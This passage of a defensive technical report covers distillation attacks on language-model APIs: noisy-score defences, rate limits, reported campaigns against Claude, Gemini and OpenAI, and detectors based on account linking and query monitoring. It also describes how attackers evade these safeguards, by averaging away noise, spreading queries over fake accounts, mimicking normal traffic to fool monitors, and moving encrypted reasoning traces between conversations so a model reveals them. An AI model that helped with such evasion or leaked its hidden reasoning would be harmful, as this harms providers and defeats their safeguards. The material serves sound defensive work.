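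v = σ² / S²

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. Accuracy falls along a similar S-shaped curve in v for every model tested, and the provider can use the curve to find the amount of noise that gives its target accuracy. Across eight language models, the resulting accuracy differed from the target by 1.4% on average.

To test the defence, the researchers trained three student models on the scores that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave for 12,042 multiple-choice questions. The column headings show the share of accuracy that the flagged account was meant to keep.

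| Model | Before the attack | No noise | 95% | 85% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, as the flagged account sees it | – | 72.0% | 68.2% | 61.2% | 53.1% |
| Student, 0.5 billion parameters | 44.1% | 51.1% | 48.9% | 48.3% | 46.4% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 59.0% | 62.1% | 61.7% | 60.0% | 58.6% |
| Student, 3 billion | 64.2% | 67.8% | 67.9% | 65.7% | 62.9% |

At the 75% setting, the two larger students were slightly worse than before the attack, but an honest customer flagged by mistake would lose 19 percentage points of accuracy. The mild setting is a poor trade-off, because that customer would lose nearly 4 points while the largest student lost nothing. Customers who read only the top answer notice less than those who use all the scores, since the noise often changes the scores without changing the answer. The method applies only to tasks where the model chooses between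 fixed options, and Wang and colleagues leave free text to future work.

Experiments with image classifiers suggest that returning coarser scores may not do much on its own to prevent extraction. Student models trained only on the labels the original model chose reached 60.5% accuracy, the same as with full scores in a related experiment, so an attacker with enough queries may not need the scores at all.

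### Why noise and limits need a joint test

An attacker can remove random noise by asking the same question many times and averaging the answers, since averaging M answers divides the variance of the noise by M. In Wang and colleagues' image experiment at the 75% setting, the student model reached 50.0% accuracy with one query per image, 56.9% with four and 60.4% with 16, which is almost the same as without the defence. The noise therefore makes an attacker send up to 16 times as many queries, which helps only if the rate limit blocks the extra queries.

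The table applies this factor to the 12,042 questions above. The true factor for language models may differ.

| Limit per account | No noise | Noise, averaged over 16 queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 a minute | 3.3 hours | 2.2 days |
| 500 a day | 24 days | 385 days |

The noise and the rate limit should be tested together. Testing the noise with one query per question would overrate it, and testing the limit without noise would underrate the protection the two provide together. The attacker in the joint test should know about the defence and divide the query budget between new and repeated questions in whatever way works best.

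The provider can also derive the noise from the question, so that repeating the question returns the same noise. In the image experiment, sending the same query 16 times then gave no improvement (50.3%). The attacker would have to reword the question each time to get fresh noise, so the joint test should include rewording.

### A limit that passes one test and fails the other

Suppose a provider sells a model that answers multiple-choice questions and returns a score for each option. The provider limits each account to 500 requests a day. In the enforcement test, every route and every combination of keys admits exactly 500 requests, so the admission ratio is 1.00 and the limit passes.

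For the effectiveness test, the provider allows no copy to close more than 20% of the gap within 30 days. The budget is 15,000 queries. The original's score of 72.0%, the student's starting score and the copy's final score come from the Caliber experiment with the 3-billion-parameter student. The control scores and the intermediate rows are invented.

| Queries | Time at 500 a day | Copy | Control | Share of gap closed |
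| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 64.2% | 64.2% | 0% |
| 1,500 | 3 days | 64.8% | 64.5% | 4% |
| 3,000 | 6 days | 65.5% | 64.8% | 10% |
| 6,000 | 12 days | 66.6% | 65.1% | 22% |
| 12,042 | 24 days | 67.8% | 65.4% | 36% |

The copy passes the 20% mark before the twelfth day, so the limit fails even though it works as specified. The attacker gets a model that is less than half the size of the original and has closed over a third of the gap, with six days left.

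On this curve, the copy reaches 20% after about 5,600 queries. A limit of 185 a day would therefore keep it below that level for a month, but the attacker could continue into the next one. Adding noise might work better. If the provider flagged the account on the first day and used the 85% setting, the copy would score 65.7% and close about 5% of the gap. The attacker would have fewer than 3,000 queries left for averaging. This defence depends on spotting the account before it has collected much.

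With 2,000 test questions, each score has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the final difference of 2.4 points between the copy and the control could be due to chance. About 14,000 questions would reduce the standard error to 0.4 points. Training several copies and controls with different random seeds would show how much the results vary between runs.

### Setting the pass mark and repeating the test

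The provider should write down the pass mark before anyone sees a result, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons why the measured leak is acceptable. It should also record the budget, the attacks, the student model, the control data, the measure and how it will treat uncertainty. A cautious rule is to require the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to be below the mark.

The mark depends on the harm. For copying, the provider could base it on how much of its lead over freely available models it can accept losing before it releases a successor. For training data, it could require every passage containing personal data to have a b of at least the yearly budget in bits plus log₂ of the number of protected passages. With a limit of 60 requests a minute and a million passages, the minimum is 24.9 + 19.9, or about 45 bits. Many models will fail this test, and the provider then has to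 remove the passages, retrain the model or filter its output, because no practical rate limit can make up the difference.

The test should include at least one attack that uses ordinary prompts, one that generates its own prompts and one designed to defeat the provider's defences. The benchmark's results for ADS show how much the choice of attacks can matter. A pass applies only to the attacks tested, so the report should list them.

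Some changes call for a new test straight away:

- a new model version, or further training of the current one
- a new response field or sampling setting
- a higher limit, a new tier, or a price cut that makes a spending cap go further
- a published attack that needs fewer queries
- a much better open model that an attacker could use as the student

The last change can raise or lower the result. A better student may learn more from each answer, but the control improves too, so copying may add less. If nothing on the list happens, repeating the copying test once or twice a year is probably enough. The calculation for training data is quick enough to run before every release.

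## Extraction spread across many accounts

Three Chinese AI companies sent Claude more than 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). That averages about 670 queries per account, which an account could send in about 11 minutes at 60 requests a minute. An ordinary per-account limit would not have stopped these accounts or made them stand out.

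The number of exchanges per account varied widely around this average. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so each must have sent more than 3,400 queries on average, about five times the overall figure. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests. A cap on total use might have caught the busiest accounts, but the operators could replace them. When Anthropic banned accounts, others took their place within hours, according to Just Security.

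### Other reported campaigns

Google has reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. The same article reports that OpenAI sent the US Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of copying American models. In April 2026, a White House memo quoted by ASIS International alleged that Chinese campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

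Anthropic published further figures in September. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, cites two of Anthropic's cases. The largest involved more than 151 million exchanges in three months. In the other, somebody forwarded almost 300,000 customers' requests to Claude in ten days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that Anthropic blamed Moonshot for the forwarding.

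On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Most of the activity came on 24 and 25 July.

| Accuser and campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | 670 in total |
| Anthropic: its largest reported case | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 | 43,000 in three months, or 480 a day |
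| Anthropic: forwarded customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 in ten days |
| OpenAI: hidden reasoning | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | 4 in two days |

Even in Anthropic's largest case, the accounts averaged fewer than 500 requests a day, the limit used in the earlier example. The accounts in the OpenAI case would have stayed within any limit that a paying customer could tolerate.

The NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The US agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They say Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its own models' programming and customer service skills. Anthropic had also accused Alibaba of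 secretly training on Claude's output, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что поймала китайский стартап Moonshot AI на дистилляции скрытых рассуждений* (2026).

### How strong the accusations are

All of these claims come from the companies that say rivals copied their models, or from the US government. Outsiders can't check most of them because the logs are private. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns "with high confidence", using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it uses the same report to argue for restricting chip exports to China.

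OpenAI is more cautious about its own case. It links the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but isn't sure that one actor was behind all of it. It also says the extraction attempts were "not necessarily successful". CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

The agencies make the boldest claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development work. At least one detail in their advisory can't be right. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. This doesn't disprove the accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the advisory's details.

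Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model through distillation. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, China's Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that the US accusations lacked factual and legal grounds, and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique. Calling the technique neutral doesn't answer the accusation, because Anthropic and the US agencies also accept that distillation is legitimate with permission. They object to the fake accounts and the breach of contract.

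In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) raises a better objection, that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models. Query counts don't measure that contribution. Khilar trained small models on mathematics answers and found that one with some existing skill gained 9.8 percentage points from 100 examples and no more than that from 900. Another, which started with almost no skill, gained 7.5 points from 1,000 examples and 15.9 from 10,000. Sixteen million exchanges could therefore have helped the three companies a lot or only a little, depending on what their models could already do.

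### Linking accounts to each other

A provider can find a campaign by looking for things that supposedly unrelated accounts have in common. Suppose accounts A and B use the same payment card, B and C connect from the same server, and C and D always start and stop within seconds of each other. The provider can then treat all four as one group, even though A and D share nothing directly.

Long chains of this kind can also link accounts that belong to strangers. A network address shared by a whole university is weak evidence that accounts are related, but a payment card used by only four accounts is much stronger evidence. The provider should therefore give more weight to rare connections and require more than one of them before it acts.

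Anthropic found DeepSeek's accounts through identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In its case involving 151 million exchanges, it could identify the accounts because they used one fixed prompt. The agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than their price suggests. An honest company that has just moved from another provider could look the same.

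Linking accounts makes rate limits useful again, because the provider can put the whole group under one limit. If the 24,000 accounts shared a limit of 60 requests a minute, they would need 185 days to send their 16 million queries, compared with 11 minutes if each account had its own limit of 60.

The method is weaker when requests arrive through a gateway or a cloud company, which may hold the payment and network records itself. According to the agencies, some intermediaries automatically obscure information about their users. The agencies recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and gateways compare what they see. Sharing a campaign's fixed prompt would expose less about honest customers than sharing payment records.

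### Comparing what accounts ask

If a careful attacker leaves no useful payment or network traces, the provider still has the queries. Khilar's paper, a single-author preprint from October 2026, examines how much they reveal. The monitor works in four steps:

1. It converts each query into an embedding, so that queries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. It summarises each account's queries for the week and measures how they differ from traffic in the previous four weeks.
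3. It searches for a group of accounts that differ from normal traffic in the same way.
4. It raises an alarm if the group is more unusual than the most unusual groups in about 99% of past weeks.

Khilar developed the monitor on about a million messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and treated each network address as one account. He then fixed all the settings and ran the monitor once on 17 later weeks of data that he had not used to design it. In each test, 50 simulated attackers replaced ordinary accounts. Together they sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 each, so none was busier than a typical user.

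The table shows how often three versions of the monitor raised an alarm. The two-scale version looks for accounts whose traffic deviates greatly from normal, the hollowed version uses only the direction of the deviation, and the multi-outlier version checks up to 20 possible groups.

| Accounts added to the traffic | Two-scale | Hollowed | Multi-outlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 attackers using a public set of maths questions | 86% | 100% | 97% |
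| The same, but half their queries are ordinary ones | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| 50 attackers imitating normal traffic as closely as possible | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 10 honest accounts running a maths benchmark | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| None (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The first row is a good result, especially since detectors that examined one account at a time caught at most 1% of such campaigns in the development data. However, the monitor flagged honest benchmarking just as often. It detects a group of accounts that turn to the same unusual topic, but testing a model differs from copying it in what the customer later does with the answers.

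The attackers also made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each test. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably without too many false alarms. Fifty attackers among 100,000 accounts would be 0.05%, so a large provider can't expect to detect 86% to 100% of campaigns in its whole traffic. Splitting the traffic into 100 smaller groups would raise the attackers' share in any group where they were concentrated, but with a 1.9% false alarm rate per group, the provider would get about two false alarms a week.

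Query monitoring looks more promising when combined with account linking. When given 30% of a campaign's accounts, the monitor could identify 96% to 100% of the campaign's total. The test favoured the monitor, because it was also given the size of the campaign and Khilar set its thresholds using the test data.

### Why an earlier detector looked better

In June 2026, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, reported detecting every batch that consisted entirely of extraction queries, with false alarms in only 0.3% of ordinary batches. Their detector uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far a batch of new queries differs from a batch of past ones:

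MMD² = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the past batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the three averages are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.35, the result is 0.20. If the two batches came from the same source, the three averages would be about equal, so the result would be close to zero.

Khilar tested an MMD detector on the WildChat development data. It caught the maths campaign in 60% of weeks and raised false alarms in 11.6%, almost 40 times the rate in the earlier study. The difference in false alarms is probably due mainly to the choice of ordinary traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong split each collection of ordinary queries at random, using 80% as the reference and 20% for testing, so the two parts differed only by chance. Real traffic changes from week to week, for example when students prepare for exams. Most of the collections in the earlier study also contained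 one kind of text, such as film reviews or news articles, and would vary less than the questions people put to a public chatbot.

They also chose a cautious threshold, set so that 95% of single comparisons between ordinary batches would fall below it. They averaged each test score over 20 reference batches, and these averages vary less than single comparisons. Ordinary batches therefore rarely reached the threshold, and the false-alarm rate was 0.3% rather than 5%.

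The two studies' results differ less than their headline figures suggest when attackers send only a small share of the queries. In batches of 1,500 queries, the June detector caught 94% of the batches when 10% of the queries came from an attacker, and 59% when 5% did. Liu, Guo and Dong did not test shares below 5%, where Khilar's detectors failed.

### What queries can't reveal

A monitor can't single out a campaign that behaves exactly like a group of real users. If such a group appears in a fraction π of weeks, and the monitor may raise false alarms in at most a fraction α, then

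chance of detecting the campaign ≤ α / π.

Suppose a class of students sends similar maths questions in one week out of ten, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most 1% of weeks. The monitor can then detect a campaign that looks like the class at most 10% of the time, because detecting it more often would mean flagging the class more often too.

Forwarded requests are the hardest case because real people wrote them. Khilar did not simulate forwarding, so accounts that forward requests may still differ from normal ones in some other way, such as jumping between many people's conversations. But the provider shouldn't count on detecting them from the content of their queries.

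Attackers without real users pay a price for blending in. In Khilar's experiments, campaigns that escaped every detector gave the student model at most 42% of the improvement that an undisguised campaign did. That result rests on one very small student and one maths test. There is also a theoretical limit. If a share p of ordinary queries would be useful to the attacker, then over n queries the attacker can add only about

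√(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

useful ones before a monitor that knows which accounts to watch would notice the change. With p = 1.48%, α = 1% and twelve weeks of 1,640 queries, ordinary traffic would contain about 291 useful queries, and the attacker could add about 51. Sending four times as many queries would only double the 51. In practice the provider doesn't know which accounts to watch, so attackers have more room than this.

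A monitor that learns from recent traffic can also start classifying a campaign as normal if the campaign grows slowly enough. This cut the hollowed version's detection rate from 98% to 32% and the other two versions' rates to almost zero. Khilar advises providers to keep an old, fixed copy of the reference data alongside the current one and to watch for drifting thresholds.

Rate limits can also help with detection. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspected group at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. Because the provider picks the times, ordinary traffic is unlikely to shift at those times by coincidence. In simulations, this exposed every campaign that moved its work to other accounts, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time. A test with twelve weekly periods also takes about three months.

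### Tying a reasoning trace to its owner

Hidden reasoning needs its own protection because an attacker may need only a few requests to get it. To avoid storing the reasoning trace, some providers return it encrypted, and the customer's program sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue its work. According to Tom's Hardware, the operators in OpenAI's case tried moving an encrypted trace from one conversation to another and getting the model there to reveal its contents. They didn't have to break the encryption, because the service held the key and would decrypt the trace for the model.

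OpenAI has fixed a flaw that let someone use another customer's encrypted trace in this way, and it now checks streamed answers for exposed reasoning. Independent researchers had found related flaws at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but could no longer carry out the same attacks after the three companies acknowledged their report.

A provider can prevent reuse by tying each trace to the organisation and conversation that produced it. This generally means including the organisation's identifier and a hash of the conversation in the data that the encryption verifies. If either has changed when the trace is returned, decryption fails.

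Anthropic applies both kinds of check, but not on every model or account. The table shows the expected results on Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the three test users from earlier, based on Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*.

| Request | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| Ana, whose account is new, continues her own conversation | The model can read the trace |
| Ana changes an earlier message first | An error, or an answer without the trace if she has chosen that option |
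| Ben, in the same organisation, continues Ana's conversation unchanged | The model can read the trace |
| Cleo, in an unlinked organisation, continues it unchanged | The service drops the trace and answers without it |
| A customer whose account dates from before 31 August 2026 changes an earlier message in their own conversation | The service accepts the change |

The last row shows a gap, because an attacker may already hold older accounts. On the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic checks for changed messages on all accounts. A tester should repeat the sequence on every model and through every cloud company that resells it. OpenAI says it still has to bring partner-hosted versions up to the standard of its own.

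Isolation does little against most model leakage, but it does block the transfer of encrypted traces between organisations. This also makes bans more effective, because an attacker can't take traces from a banned account and decode them through a new one. Isolation doesn't stop a customer from persuading the model to write its reasoning into an ordinary answer. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had prompted Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, which requires no encrypted trace.

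### Anthropic's results from October 2026

Anthropic uses classifiers (programs that sort requests into permitted and forbidden ones) to block requests like these. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a two-stage classifier for extraction attempts, along with account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that "early evidence" suggests its new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company claims a false-positive rate below 0.1% and has banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic named Z.ai as one company that had tried to distil Claude. Z.ai did not immediately reply to a request for comment.

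The 90% to 99% refers to reasoning tokens extracted on Anthropic's own platform. Anthropic made the measurement itself, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* stresses that nobody has audited it independently. The figure has three weaknesses as a measure of success:

- Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If some attackers found a method it doesn't detect, the measured amount would fall even though the copying continued.
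- It covers reasoning, not the final answers, which are also useful for training.
- A copy's quality doesn't fall in proportion to the data. In Khilar's experiment, a student trained on a tenth of the examples kept almost half of the improvement.

A reduction of this size will probably still seriously hinder anyone who wants reasoning traces in bulk. But according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

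### What customers pay for it

Some honest developers have had to change their software. Many programs shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary, and others add reminders or change the available tools partway through. Anthropic now rejects such edits on the affected accounts unless the developer lets it drop the reasoning traces. It warns that dropping them can greatly increase output tokens, which the customer pays for. It offers its own ways to summarise conversations and change tools without failing the check.

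Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its filters block before the model answers. The charge is meant to make repeated attempts expensive, but customers whose legitimate requests are blocked by mistake pay too. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of requests, the highest rate consistent with Anthropic's claim, a developer who sends 100,000 requests a day would have about 100 wrongly blocked. An automated agent that makes 200 requests per task would have at least one wrongly blocked in 18% of its tasks, assuming that the errors are independent. They may not be, and a few customers could then get most of the wrongful blocks.

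Anthropic pays a price as well. It says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers when the provider suspects distillation. This could harm honest customers more than blocking would, because they wouldn't know anything was wrong. In the earlier experiment with noisy scores, the strongest setting reduced a flagged customer's accuracy by 19 percentage points. A provider that uses this method should at least have a person review the account first.

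### Testing with campaigns of known size

A provider can't work out its detection rate from the campaigns it has caught, because it doesn't know how many it missed. It can insert simulated campaigns into a copy of its real traffic instead:

1. Take a year of logs and use the first nine months to design the detector and set its thresholds. Then freeze everything.
2. Write down the pass mark, such as finding a 500-account campaign before it has sent 100,000 queries while wrongly flagging no more than 20 customers a week.
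3. Create campaigns of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 accounts. Some should use one fixed prompt, some a public data set, some a mixture with ordinary queries, and some requests that real customers wrote.
4. Create honest groups that might look similar, such as researchers who run a benchmark from ten accounts, a class with the same homework, and a company whose backup accounts take over when one reaches its limit.
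5. Run the detector on the last three months, with and without each campaign. Count a success only if the alarm sounds with the campaign and not without it.

Testing on random splits of the same weeks can't replace testing on later weeks, as the June study's false-alarm rate shows. Even if the detector raises no false alarm in 13 weeks, its weekly false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as for leaks. Testing many groups of accounts within each week doesn't lower that limit much, because the groups all share that week's news, holidays and exam dates.

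The report should state how many queries the campaign had sent before the first alarm, since the attacker keeps the answers. Khilar's best detectors typically caught the undisguised campaign in its first week, after about 1,640 queries. Those were enough to improve the student by 8.8 points, more than half of what it gained from 10,000 examples. The report should also state how many of the campaign's accounts the alarm identified. In the development data, nearly all the accounts that the two-scale version flagged were attackers, but it found only 12% to 31% of the attacking accounts, so banning just the flagged ones would leave most of the campaign running.

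Simulated accounts in a log have no payment cards or network connections, so this test can't measure how well the provider links accounts. That requires a live exercise, in which a team that the detection staff don't know about can open 50 accounts, spread them over the provider's own API and any partner that agrees to take part, and send harmless queries for several weeks. The provider then measures how long each account stays open and whether finding one leads to the others.

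Providers should count false alarms by the number of customers affected, because an alarm that names 30 accounts may involve one company or 30. Each of those customers could lose access, receive worse answers or have to prove its identity. The provider should also record how long these effects last.

### When most alarms are wrong

Campaign accounts are rare, so even a fairly accurate detector can flag more honest accounts than campaign ones. Suppose campaigns control 2,000 of a provider's million accounts, and the other 998,000 belong to honest customers with one account each. The query monitor flags 90% of campaign accounts and 1% of honest ones. Among those flagged, the provider then finds shared payment or network details for 80% of the campaign accounts and 2% of the honest ones.

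| Stage | Campaign accounts | Honest customers | Share of accounts that belong to a campaign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All accounts | 2,000 | 998,000 | 0.2% |
| Flagged by the query monitor | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15% |
| Also linked to other flagged accounts | 1,440 | 200 | 88% |

If the provider banned everyone the monitor flagged, it would cut off almost 10,000 honest customers to remove 1,800 campaign accounts. After the second check, about 200 honest customers are still flagged, few enough for staff to review by hand.

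The 2% is too low if the two signals tend to occur together. Colleagues who run the same benchmark often share an office network and a payment card, so customers the monitor wrongly flags are more likely than others to fail the second check. If 10% of them did, 998 would remain and the share of campaign accounts would fall to 59%. Until someone reviews a linked group, the provider can put it under one shared rate limit instead of banning it. Honest customers would then have slower service for a few days but keep their access.
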